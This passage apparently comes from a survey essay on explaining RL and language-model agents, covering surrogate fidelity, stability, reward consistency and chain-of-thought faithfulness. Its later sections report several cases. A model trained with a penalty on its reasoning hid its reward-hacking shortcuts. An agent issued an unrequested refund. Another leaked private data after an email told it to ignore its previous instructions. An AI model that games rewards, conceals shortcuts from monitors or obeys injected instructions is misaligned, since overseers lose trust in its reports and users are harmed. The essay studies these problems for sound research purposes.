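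In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the decision tree matched the agent's actions more closely than RuleFit did, but it earned 17% of the agent's return, while RuleFit earned 85%. In Inverted Double Pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist had the same error but very different returns. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues attribute such cases to small deviations that compound over time. The shape of the error may also matter, because a decision tree gives one fixed action throughout each region and changes abruptly at the boundaries, which could easily disrupt a balancing task.

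In Half Cheetah and a reaching task, by contrast, lower error always came with higher return. The conflict between fidelity and reward consistency is worst in tasks where a small mistake can end the episode.

ORCAID's surrogate earned 103% of the agent's return in Inverted Double Pendulum, so it does not account exactly for the agent's rewards. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also deliberately looked for such improvements. They took a rule from a surrogate, mirrored its conditions, as one might swap left and right, and made the agent follow the mirrored rule. In a swimming task, 61% of their tests improved the return, by up to 4.2%. A higher return showed that the agent had been acting badly in the mirrored situation. This is a good way to find faults in an agent, but the combined policy no longer describes what the agent does.

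In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested explanations written in words. A user can ask when the agent takes an action, and the system answers with the most common conditions, such as a weak signal and a low tilt. The researchers convert these answers into rules. If the same conditions appear under several actions, the rules output the action the agent took most often. If no conditions fit, they use the nearest ones. The researchers can then compare the rules with the agent's recorded actions, and can also run the task using the rules in place of the agent.

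One task was to tilt mobile-phone antennas in a simulator, where the reward depended on coverage and signal quality. The agent earned a reward of 11.08 per episode.

| Rules | Agreement with recorded actions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels per feature, fewer conflicting conditions | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| Two levels per feature, older method | 72.0% | 10.54 |
| Six levels per feature | 78.9% | 9.94 |
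| Six levels per feature, tuned for fidelity | 80.2% | 10.10 |

Both sets of rules with six levels, such as "low" or "very high", agreed with the agent more often but earned less reward. The differences in reward are small and have no margins of error, so the order could change with more simulations. Terra and colleagues recommend six levels for explaining the agent and two for replacing it. Zhou proposed the same division by purpose for rules extracted from classifiers.

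In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, tuning the rules for fidelity improved both fidelity and reward. Agreement rose from 91.6% to 93.7%, and the average reward rose from −68.8 to −63.4, where −100 means failure. But across all the tasks, removing conflicting conditions from the rules lowered the average reward while leaving agreement almost unchanged. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the rules performed badly. Terra and colleagues attribute this to a few mistakes in critical states, but fidelity was also low. In Cart Pole, the rules matched only about 73% of recorded actions, even though the game has only two actions.

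*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* measures the fidelity of logical rules without running them. Its "activation rate" is the share of the agent's actions that the rules also recommend in the same state. For two agents that fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse, the rate rose during training from about 8% to almost 30%, then levelled off while their return was still rising. The measure doesn't penalise rules for recommending other actions as well, so rules that recommended every action in every state would score 100%.

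### Can a short explanation be completely faithful?

Each conflict so far involves a surrogate that is too simple to copy the agent. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) makes the practical point that if a tree approximates the agent poorly, it also performs poorly. A better method might find a short surrogate that copies the agent exactly, but a recent proof limits how often this can happen. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, show that the following four conditions cannot all hold:

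- the environment is complex;
- the AI system performs well;
- people can interpret the explanation;
- the explanation is completely faithful.

Interpretability is hard to define, so they use a minimum requirement, which is that the explanation has to be short. Complete faithfulness means that a computer could work out from the explanation, to any precision, how likely the system is to give each output. They measure performance by the probability $Q(y \mid x)$ that the system gives to the right output $y$ for an input $x$. The complexity of the environment is $C(y \mid x)$, the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$, averaged over cases. This length is known as Kolmogorov complexity. If $\ell$ is the length of the explanation in computer code, then for every case

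$$-\log Q(y \mid x) + \ell + 2\log(\ell+1) \ \ge\ C(y \mid x) + c$$

where $c$ is a constant that does not depend on the system or the case.

The inequality holds because anyone with a completely faithful explanation can compute the probability of every output, and so can pick out the right one with a code of about $-\log Q(y \mid x)$ symbols. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces $y$, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program. Suppose the right answer takes at least 10,000 bits to produce, and the system is good enough that a 1,000-bit code picks it out. Ignoring the smaller terms, the explanation then needs about 9,000 bits, which makes it nearly as long as the answer.

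For a single decision by a typical agent, this limit is very weak. The delivery robot has three actions, so two bits are enough to specify one of them. Five are enough for an Atari game with 18 actions. $C(y \mid x)$ is therefore never more than a few bits above a constant, and the inequality does not rule out a short and completely faithful explanation of why the agent took that action. The limit is most restrictive for systems that produce long texts or images.

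It becomes more relevant to a surrogate, which has to cover the whole policy. We can treat a long list of states as the input and the agent's actions in all of them as the output. If the agent is deterministic and the explanation completely faithful, $Q$ is 1 and the first term disappears. The explanation then cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that reproduces the agent's actions. For the delivery robot, that program is short however long the list is, and the tree with two questions is readable, completely faithful and earns the full 9.4. If an agent's actions follow no short rule, no short surrogate can be completely faithful.

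Nobody can compute whether a given task has a short solution. Suzuki and Wang accept that their measure of complexity is practically impossible to calculate, and they only hypothesize that tasks such as writing text have no short solution. The poor results of trees in the StarCraft battles with eight soldiers are equally consistent with the task having no short solution and with it having one that is awkward to write as a tree.

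The proof also covers only complete faithfulness, so it does not show how much fidelity a short surrogate must give up. A surrogate that agrees with the agent in 99.9% of states is not completely faithful but could be good enough for most purposes. The proof does not show that a short surrogate must earn less either, because performance in the inequality is the probability of the right output, not the return. The robot's battery tree earns the full return even though it chooses the wrong action on 35% of trips.

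Suzuki and Wang mention that accepting a weaker system is one way to keep complete faithfulness. An operator who lets a readable tree run the task has a perfect explanation of its behaviour, but may lose performance. Otherwise, they recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. VIPER's weights do this on the assumption that reward is what matters. That suits a company that wants to know when its robots need charging, but not people near the school on the left-hand route, because the battery tree sends the robot past the school on every delivery, while the real robot goes that way on only half of them.

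## When stability and fidelity conflict

The delivery robot charges when its battery is below 0.3 and otherwise follows the sign. Reversing the sign changes the robot's route at a battery level of 0.31 but has no effect at 0.29. Suppose an attribution gives the sign a weight of 1 when the sign decides the action and 0 when it doesn't. The attribution is exactly right at both levels, but the weight changes by 1 while the battery level changes by only 0.02, a rate of 50. Between 0.299 and 0.301, the rate is 500.

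Averaging the weight over nearby states makes it more stable. If a researcher averages it over all battery levels within 0.1 of the present one, the range at 0.29 runs from 0.19 to 0.39. The sign decides the route in 45% of that range, so the weight is 0.45. At 0.31 the weight is 0.55, so it now changes by only 0.1 between the two levels, a rate of 5. But at 0.29 the explanation gives the sign this weight even though the robot is going to charge whatever the sign shows.

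A wider average makes the explanation more stable but causes more errors. With averaging over a distance $h$ on either side, the weight climbs steadily from 0 to 1 between $0.3-h$ and $0.3+h$. Throughout this band, which is $2h$ wide, the weight changes at a rate of $1/(2h)$ and is wrong. Cutting the rate to a tenth makes the band ten times as wide. At $h = 0.1$, the band contains 20% of the robot's trips.

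The averaged weight would be right if the robot's battery sensor could be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every error equally likely. A robot with a true level of 0.29 would then follow the sign 45% of the time. Averaging is appropriate when the range matches a real uncertainty like this. If it is used only to make the scores steadier, it describes the neighbouring states instead of the present one.

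### Jumps in the output

Sengupta and colleagues prove a general version of this conflict. They call an explanation $E$ locally faithful to a model $f$ at $x$ if there is a constant $c > 0$ such that, for every $x'$ near $x$,

$$d\big(E(x), E(x')\big) \ \ge\ c\,\|f(x) - f(x')\|$$

Local faithfulness requires the explanations of two nearby inputs to differ by at least a fixed proportion $c$ of the difference in output. This condition is meant to exclude constant explanations. The theorem is that if the output jumps at $x$, no locally faithful explanation is stable there. At a jump, some arbitrarily small changes to the input alter the output by at least a fixed amount $\eta$, so the explanation must change by at least $c\eta$.

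Such jumps are normal for agents that choose among a few actions. A neural network's outputs usually change gradually with the state, but the action with the highest output can change abruptly. Suppose the robot's network estimates the value of charging at 8 for all battery levels near the threshold, and the value of driving at 7.9 when the level is 0.299 and 8.1 when it is 0.301. A change of only 0.2 in the estimate for driving switches the robot from charging to driving. An explanation of the action therefore has to change abruptly, even though an explanation of the estimates could change gradually.

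However, local faithfulness is a stricter condition than fidelity. Sengupta and colleagues' example of perfect stability is a linear model explained by its list of weights. That explanation is exactly right and the same for every input, but it fails the local faithfulness condition because the output varies. A faithful explanation has to change when the decision starts to depend on something else, but the output can change without that happening. If the robot had only one road and no sign, "the battery level" would explain both charging and driving, and the explanation could stay the same when the robot switched between them. The theorem fits the actual robot because the sign begins to matter at the same battery level at which the action switches.

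Sengupta and colleagues suggest smoothing the model, averaging over a distribution of inputs, or measuring stability only away from the jumps. Agarwal and colleagues took the last approach, which excludes states where a small error in the battery reading would change the robot's action.

### Explanations that show how to change an outcome

Stability and fidelity can also conflict when the output has no jumps. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) studies attributions meant to show people how to change a decision about them, such as a loan decision. This is a demanding kind of fidelity, because the explanation must correctly identify which changes to the input would work.

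They assume that a person with features $x$ can reach any alternative $y$ within a distance $\delta$, possibly with further restrictions, and is satisfied if the utility $u(x,y)$ is at least $\tau$. An attribution $\varphi$ is recourse sensitive if it points towards a satisfactory alternative whenever one exists:

$$\varphi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x), \qquad \alpha > 0, \quad \|x-y\| \le \delta, \quad u(x,y) \ge \tau$$

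An attribution of any length can be recourse sensitive, as long as it points in a direction that works. Stability here means only that $\varphi$ is continuous, with no limit on how fast it may change. Even with these lenient definitions, Fokkema and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

For example, suppose someone can change $x$ by up to 1 and wants to raise the output of $f(x) = x^2$ by at least 0.5.

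- If $x$ is below −0.25, only a move to the left works, so the attribution must be negative.
- If $x$ is above 0.25, only a move to the right works, so it must be positive.
- In between, either direction works, so it may be negative or positive but not zero.

A continuous attribution cannot get from negative to positive without passing through zero, and a zero gives the person no direction at all.

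Every continuous method must therefore fail on some models. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, gives $2x$ for this function and fails only at $x = 0$. Integrated gradients can fail much more widely. Fokkema and colleagues apply it to the bell-shaped function $e^{-x^2}$, with the peak as the baseline, for someone who wants to lower the output. The attribution is negative on both sides of the peak, so a person far to the right who followed it would move back towards the peak, where the output is higher. The theorem doesn't require a failure this large, since an attribution of $x$ would point the right way everywhere except at the peak.

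Another test used a simple program that rejects profile photographs when the person and the background are too similar in brightness. For one rejected photograph, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all produced flat maps. Editing the photograph according to these maps would not have changed the contrast, but darkening the background would have.

When someone wants a particular classification, the set of points with more than one nearest solution has zero volume. Fokkema and colleagues argue that many people may still be close to such a point, and that each of them has a near neighbour who gets very different advice. They nevertheless put recourse ahead of stability, which seems right for this purpose, because two similar people are better off with opposite but workable advice than with none.

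Advice can change continuously even when the action jumps. For someone who wants the delivery robot to drive, the advice could be how much more charge it needs, which is 0.01 at a battery level of 0.29 and zero at 0.31, with no jump in between. Fokkema and colleagues prove that such advice is possible for a continuous classification score whenever the acceptable states form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Battery levels of 0.3 and above form a convex set. If the robot stopped whenever its motor was too cold or too hot, the temperatures at which it stops would not form a convex set, and someone who wanted to stop it might have to choose between cooling and heating the motor.

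### Retraining with correlated features

Retraining creates another conflict, because two training runs can produce models that use different features to do the same job. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as their average absolute SHAP value. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that feature has the higher attribution in the model.
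- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

A feature ranking cannot be faithful, stable and complete if the order of importance of two features reverses between training runs. Suppose one run produces a robot that relies more on its battery reading than on its low-battery lamp, and another run produces a robot that relies more on the lamp. A complete ranking has to put one of the two first, say the battery reading. If the ranking is also stable, it puts the battery reading first for both robots, so it is unfaithful to the robot that relies more on the lamp.

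Correlation between features makes opposite orders likely, although this proof does not assume it. If two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each will rank above the other in about half of the runs, so any fixed order will be wrong for about half of the models.

Caraker and colleagues distinguish between explaining what one model learned and explaining what models of its kind generally learn. They prove that a single complete ranking can't do both when the models disagree.

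They also surveyed 77 public data sets to see how often models disagree in practice. For each, they trained 20 models with XGBoost, a program that builds ensembles of decision trees, changing only the random seed. They counted a data set as unstable if more than 10% of the models reversed the usual order of any pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. By this test, 52 of the data sets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

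Part of this rise comes from the test itself, because one unstable pair is enough to count a data set as unstable, and larger data sets have more pairs. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, since a test with 20 models will miss some unstable pairs. But chance can also make a fairly stable pair look unstable. A pair that reverses in 5% of runs has about an 8% chance of crossing the threshold, so a data set with many such pairs could easily count as unstable.

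High correlation between features is not enough to make their ranking unstable. In data from the company Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age mattered about three times as much. Instability also requires some source of variation in the training procedure. With random sampling of the data turned off, all 50 XGBoost models in one test gave the same ranking, whatever the seed.

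### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to give up completeness. Their method, DASH, works as follows:

1. Train a number of models, typically 25, with different random seeds.
2. Compute the importance of every feature in each model.
3. Average the results across the models.
4. Report a tie between two features if the average gap between them is too small to distinguish from chance.

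The number of models required depends on how the average gap between two features, $\Delta$, compares with its standard deviation across models, $\sigma$. To get the order right 95% of the time takes about

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. If the gap is as large as its standard deviation, three are enough. For one pair of tumour measurements in a breast cancer data set, the gap was only 0.15 standard deviations, which calls for about 120. In tests on artificial data with correlated features, the order of a pair reversed between 16% and 19% of the time with single models and between 3% and 4% with averages over 25.

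Caraker and colleagues tested this approach in a simulated lending system, training 25 models on loan applications with several correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given for rejection depended on which model the lender consulted. Averaging gave every applicant a stable main reason, with a tie between kinds of income in 12% of cases. But a lender normally decides with one model, and the averaged reason may not be why that model rejected someone.

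The same problem would arise with the robots. If half rely on the battery reading and half on the lamp, averaging their attributions gives a tie, which fairly describes what robots trained this way tend to use but is wrong for every individual robot. A technician who needs to know whether a broken lamp will disable a particular robot needs that robot's own attribution. When someone is debugging a model in use, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's SHAP values with a warning about instability.

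Their setting is supervised learning, so applying the theorem to agents is an inference. The impossibility itself does extend to agents, because the proof requires only two models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders, regardless of how they learned. Training runs of Afifi's route-planning networks agreed on the most influential customer only about half the time, which suggests that such disagreements occur. The 68% figure does not carry over to agents. Retrained agents can differ in their behaviour as well as in the features they use, and training 25 of them may take far more computation than training 25 ensembles of trees.

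### Small changes to the reward

An agent's policy can also change because its designers adjust the reward. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses how sensitive the best policy is to such adjustments. The best achievable action values are not very sensitive, because an adjustment that changes no reward by more than $\varepsilon$ changes none of these values by more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, changing every reward by at most 0.01 changes these values by at most 0.1.

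The optimal policy has no such guarantee. When two actions tie for the highest value, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make either one the only best choice. The delivery robot's two routes are tied because each gives a reward of 10. If its designers add a bonus of 0.001 for going left, the only optimal policy is to go left on every drive and ignore the sign. The bonus raises the value of driving from 10 to 10.001 but changes the route on half of all drives.

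Policies without near-ties are less sensitive to small changes in the rewards. Xu's limit implies that if the best action leads the next by more than $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, changing each reward by up to $\varepsilon$ cannot displace it. When the robot's battery is low, charging leads driving by 28. Each of the robot's decisions is separate, so later rewards don't matter and $\gamma$ can be set to zero. The robot would therefore still charge after any change of less than 14 to each reward.

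Xu is mainly interested in language models, where many different answers can earn the same reward. A small bonus for a particular format could therefore abruptly change their style. But the results concern optimal policies, and a bonus of 0.001 may have no effect on a real training algorithm. They show that a small change in reward can make very different behaviour optimal, but not how often training produces such a change.

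### The same rewards from a different policy

The robot's policy can change even without a bonus. Under the original rewards, following the sign and always going left are equally good, so retraining with a new random seed could produce either. Suppose the retrained robot still charges when its battery is below 0.3 but otherwise always goes left. The table compares it with the original robot. The last three rows are for a battery level of 0.8 and a sign that points left.

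| | Original robot | Retrained robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward per trip | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Reward for charging | 8 | 8 |
| Reward for driving | 10 | 10 |
| Feature needed to preserve the reward | battery | battery |
| Effect of reversing the sign | robot goes right | none |
| Shapley credit to the sign for going left | 0.425 | 0 |

A faithful account of the robots' actions differs between the two, while an account of their rewards is the same for both. Reward consistency and stability therefore both favour the reward-based account here. A test that compared explanations before and after retraining would score that account higher, even though the robot's behaviour has changed.

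This stability is useful to an operator who wants to know what the robot will earn or when it needs charging. It would be a serious defect for someone concerned about the school on the left-hand route, because retraining has doubled the trips past it. The rewards also match here because neither route is slower or riskier. If one were, a retrained robot with a different policy would usually earn different rewards, and an accurate account of them would have to change too.

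Stability and fidelity can conflict. As the battery rises from 0.29 to 0.31, the correct forecast of the reward jumps from 8 to 10, so a forecast that changed only gradually would be wrong. But the sign's credit for the reward is zero at both levels, so the two criteria don't conflict there.

### Can explanations avoid the conflict?

Smoothing can apply to the agent instead of the explanation. A common method, entropy regularisation, adds a bonus for randomness during training. For a finite set of actions, the best policy then takes each one with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ includes the value of future randomness and $\alpha$ controls the size of the bonus. Xu proves that this policy changes gradually with the reward. If no reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the best policies before and after the change, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, satisfy

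$$d_{TV}(\pi_1, \pi_2) \ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}$$

The left side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of actions in a state.

With $\alpha = 1$, the delivery robot at a high battery level would go left 47% of the time, go right 47% of the time and charge 6% of the time. A bonus of 0.001 for going left would raise that probability by only about 0.0002. The average reward would fall slightly, from 9.4 to 9.31. But the robot would no longer follow the sign, because the routes have equal value and the formula gives them equal probability. The explanation would be more stable because the agent itself had changed, and people who relied on the robot to obey the sign would dislike the change.

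Another option is to give several explanations at once. Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting every direction that would help. For $f(x) = x^2$, the set is "left" below −0.25, "left or right" between −0.25 and 0.25, and "right" above 0.25. The set gains or loses an option at each boundary, but nearby inputs always share at least one. Ranking correlated features as tied similarly avoids an arbitrary order. Both approaches give the reader less specific guidance, and a tie produced by averaging over models can also be false for the model in use.

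An explanation keeps more of the detail if it states the region in which it holds. At a battery level of 0.31, the explanation could be that the robot goes left because the sign points left, and would do so at any level of 0.3 or above. At 0.29, the explanation could be that the robot charges at any level below 0.3, whatever the sign shows. The explanation still changes at the threshold, but someone reading the first one can see that a drop of just over 0.01 would change the decision. Elashkin and Grumberg's search could find such regions for small tasks.

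One rule describes the delivery robot at every battery level: charge below 0.3, otherwise follow the sign. The rule is completely faithful, and because it never changes with battery level, it is stable without smoothing. It fails Sengupta and colleagues' condition for local faithfulness, which is further evidence that the condition is too strict. The robot's conflict between stability and fidelity comes from describing each decision separately with a list of weights. A rule for the whole policy avoids that conflict, but only for agents whose behaviour fits a rule short enough to read. Even then, the rule would have to change if retraining produced a robot that always went left.

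## Language-model agents that explain themselves

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a search query, a command to a program or a message to a customer. Some agents also write a passage of reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and most will give reasons afterwards if asked. Unlike a heat map or a decision tree, these explanations are produced by the agent itself, so whatever distorts its decision can distort its explanation too. They are also part of the agent's output, so training can reward or penalise them.

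The three criteria still apply. Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot. At a battery level of 0.8, it turns left and writes that it turned because the sign points left.

| Criterion | Question | Check for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Does altering the factors it mentions change the decision? | Reverse the sign and see whether the robot turns right |
| Stability | Do the stated reasons survive rewording or resampling? | Write "charge" instead of "battery" in the prompt, or generate the explanation again, and see whether it still names the sign |
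| Reward consistency | Does the stated aim fit what earned the agent its reward? | Reject "I turned left to earn more", because both routes give 10 |

Language models are very good at writing plausible text, so a reader can learn little about fidelity from how sensible an explanation sounds.

### Training a model to name what influenced it

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained two small language models to mention a factor exactly when it had influenced them. Their test works as follows:

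1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. In one example, Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say whether the motive was to be helpful or to take credit.
2. The researchers insert one word or phrase, such as "secretly", and the model answers again.
3. In a separate prompt, the model sees the altered question with its new answer and explains that answer.
4. The researchers check whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentions the insertion.

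Let $I$ be 1 if the answer changed and 0 if not, and let $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if not. The reward for each explanation, and the score for a whole data set, are

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{Phi-CCT} = \operatorname{Corr}(I, M)$$

The insertion changed the answer in half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would earn an average reward of 0.5 and a score of zero. A model that mentioned it in 40 of 50 examples where it changed the answer, and in 10 of 50 where it did not, would earn an average reward of 0.8 and a score of 0.6.

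Cheah and colleagues first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For random words, the correlation between these yes-or-no answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.537 for Llama3.1-8B and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen3-8B. But when the models had to explain an answer, they still failed to name the influences they had learned to detect. Reinforcement learning with the reward above taught them to name these influences.

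| Insertion | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| Hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" | 0.664 | 0.607 |

If both kinds of error are equally common, a score of 0.664 means the explanation is right about the insertion 83% of the time, and 0.404 means 70%. The paper gives the same two scores for hints and for the yes-or-no training, which was a different task, so one pair may be a copying error.

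The skill carried over to data sets the models had not seen in training, with scores up to 0.691. It hardly carried over to new kinds of influence. Llama3.1-8B scored 0.178 on hints after training only on random words, which the researchers take as a sign that it had partly learned a general rule. Training on hints did not help with random words, and Qwen3-8B showed no transfer in either direction. This limits the method's use, because the influences that matter most in practice may be ones that nobody included in training.

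The researchers also looked for signs that the models were gaming the reward. The models did not copy more of the prompt into their explanations, but they wrote shorter ones, especially when they mentioned no influence. A shorter explanation is less likely to mention an irrelevant word, but it also gives a reader less to check.

Training can change a model's answers as well as its explanations. Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the original model's answers and used those labels throughout. The final scores use the trained model's answers, so part of the gain may come from answers changing to match the old labels. The researchers did not measure this effect, or whether the models became worse at the tasks.

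The test also covers only the inserted factor, so an explanation could be right about "secretly" and wrong about everything else. The program that detects mentions searches for forms of the inserted word, so it misses paraphrases and would count as a mention a sentence that named the word only to deny its influence.

*Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) describes a broader measure, which compares an attribution for the model's decision with one for its explanation. How closely the two matched had little to do with whether the model's answers were correct, and training on preferences between explanations improved the match without making the answers worse. But the measure depends on the attributions being accurate.

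### Stated reasons and internal signals

In Cheah and colleagues' test, the explanation comes after the answer and so cannot have caused it. When a model reasons first, its action may depend on what it writes. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied this with an assistant that follows a group conversation and repeatedly decides whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice in about 13% of these decisions.

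Asking Qwen3-8B for reasoning changed its behaviour. Without reasoning, it spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, it did so at only 23%, but the share of moments when it should have spoken and didn't rose from 3% to 58%. The researchers' best policy was a version trained to give only a decision, which left no reasoning to inspect. Switching on reasoning can change the policy itself, which computing an attribution does not do.

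Mendi and Bent then used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations, to predict whether the model would speak. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a case where the model spoke above one where it stayed silent, so 0.5 is chance. Before the reasoning began, the score was 0.66, barely above the 0.63 that a classifier achieved from the words of the prompt alone. It was no higher than 0.68 three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.98 at the end. In the version trained to decide directly, it was 0.997 before the model wrote anything. The reasoning model therefore seems to have decided late, rather than justifying a decision it had already made. The evidence is weaker for complete conversations, where the probes had modest success in predicting the decision before the reasoning began.

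A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it, so the researchers also interfered with the reasoning. Cutting it off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format, so the 27.7% figure alone does not establish that the model relied on the missing half. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is better evidence that the content matters, since it measures how many more decisions stayed the same when half of the real reasoning was kept.

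The model's stated reasons were harder to verify. Each conversation was built around one of five types of reason for speaking, such as correcting a fact or supplying data, and GPT-5 sorted the stated reasons into the same types. In 89 cases the stated type differed from the intended one. Before the model wrote its reasoning, a probe of its activations predicted the intended type in 35% of these cases and the stated type in 26%. Afterwards, it predicted the intended type in 20% and the stated type in 40%. The model's internal state seems to have moved towards its stated reason, but by then the activations also encoded the text it had just written, so the probe may only have been detecting that text.

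Mendi and Bent conclude that the model constructs its stated reason while it writes. They report that in every policy, the probe's match with the stated type largely disappears when measured before the reasoning. Their figures include an exception, a version trained for accuracy in which the probe matched the stated type in 51% of cases both before and after the reasoning. Neither result was statistically significant, so it remains unclear whether that version constructs its reason while writing.

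Stability is also hard to measure. To tell whether rewording a prompt has changed the stated reason, someone has to decide when two texts give the same reason. In these experiments, two people who sorted 120 of the model's explanations into types chose the same type only 38% of the time. A low stability score could therefore come from inconsistent sorting rather than from the model.

### Why one training run is not enough

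Mendi and Bent also tried to train for fidelity. They gave the model a bonus when its decision was correct and depended on its reasoning:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,d)$$

Here $d$ is 1 if cutting the reasoning off partway changes the decision, and 0 if not. They trained three models with the bonus and three with a reward for accuracy alone, changing the random seed each time. The table shows how much each model's decisions depended on the content of its reasoning, as measured by the comparison with filler. The untrained model scored 0.126.

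| Seed | Accuracy only | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.080 |
| 2 | −0.070 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.063 |

A researcher who had used only the second seed would have reported that the bonus raised dependence by 0.18, while one who had used only the third would have reported a fall of about 0.05. All six scores were statistically significant, but those tests only account for the choice of conversations, not for variation between training runs. Mendi and Bent therefore recommend treating the training run as the unit of comparison. The average score is higher with the bonus, but the three accuracy runs differ from one another by more than the two averages do, and all six scores are below the untrained model's.

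The bonus probably failed because it did not control for format. A model could earn it by relying on the presence of a reasoning passage, regardless of the passage's content.

The warning also applies to Cheah and colleagues' results. Their confidence intervals come from resampling test examples, so they do not cover variation between training runs. A rise from near zero to 0.5 is probably too large for the random seed to explain, but the seed could explain the transfer score of 0.178.

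### Penalising what a model writes

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the written reasoning that served as the model's explanation. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that score well without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

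Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to the frequency of words about shortcuts, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring only the written reasoning would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

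In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The comparison covers only two runs, but the drop in mentions under the penalty was large, and it was the change that the penalty encouraged.

The delivery robot example shows why such a penalty can backfire. Suppose the left-hand route past the school now gives a reward of 12 and the right-hand route gives 10. The owners want the robot to avoid the school, so they deduct 3 whenever its explanation mentions driving past the school.

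| Behaviour | Route reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left and mention the school | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Go right | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go left and leave out the school | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Training favours the last option. If the owners deducted 3 for the route itself, going right would give the most reward, and the robot would gain nothing by hiding where it went. Similarly, when Dembinsky and colleagues penalised image classifiers' attributions, the attributions became more plausible, but their fidelity did not reliably improve.

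Cheah and colleagues' reward also depends on what the model writes, but it compares the text with a measured effect on the model's answer. The reward is lower if the text omits an influential factor or mentions an irrelevant one. Trainers must be able to insert the factor and check its effect, which they can't do for a shortcut they haven't discovered. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That removes one incentive to hide shortcuts, but Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training can favour self-serving reasoning even when the reasoning is never scored.

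### Tracing an action from outside

Researchers can also look for the causes of an action without relying on the agent's account. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, start with a complete record of what the agent read, remembered, wrote and did. They reveal the record to the model one step at a time and measure how likely the model is to produce the action that the agent eventually took. If $C_1, \dots, C_i$ are the first $i$ steps and $a$ is the action, the score for step $i$ is

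$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1})$$

In one example, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund that nobody requested. The method traces this to a stored memory that earlier refunds had received high ratings. If the probability of a refund were 2% after the customer's question, 60% after the agent retrieved the memory and 66% after its next thought, the memory would score log 30, or 3.4, and the thought 0.1.

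The method then scores each sentence $s$ in the most influential steps. It adds the fall in log probability when the sentence is removed to the change when only that sentence remains. The probability given the full context cancels out, which leaves

$$\phi(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid \text{context without } s)$$

The method gives a sentence a high score if the agent's action is likely given that sentence alone and unlikely given the rest of the context. In one case, a financial assistant instructed to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring sentences came from the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had helped to earn $800. In another case, an agent leaked private data after opening an email, and the method picked out the sentence in the email that told the agent to ignore its previous instructions.

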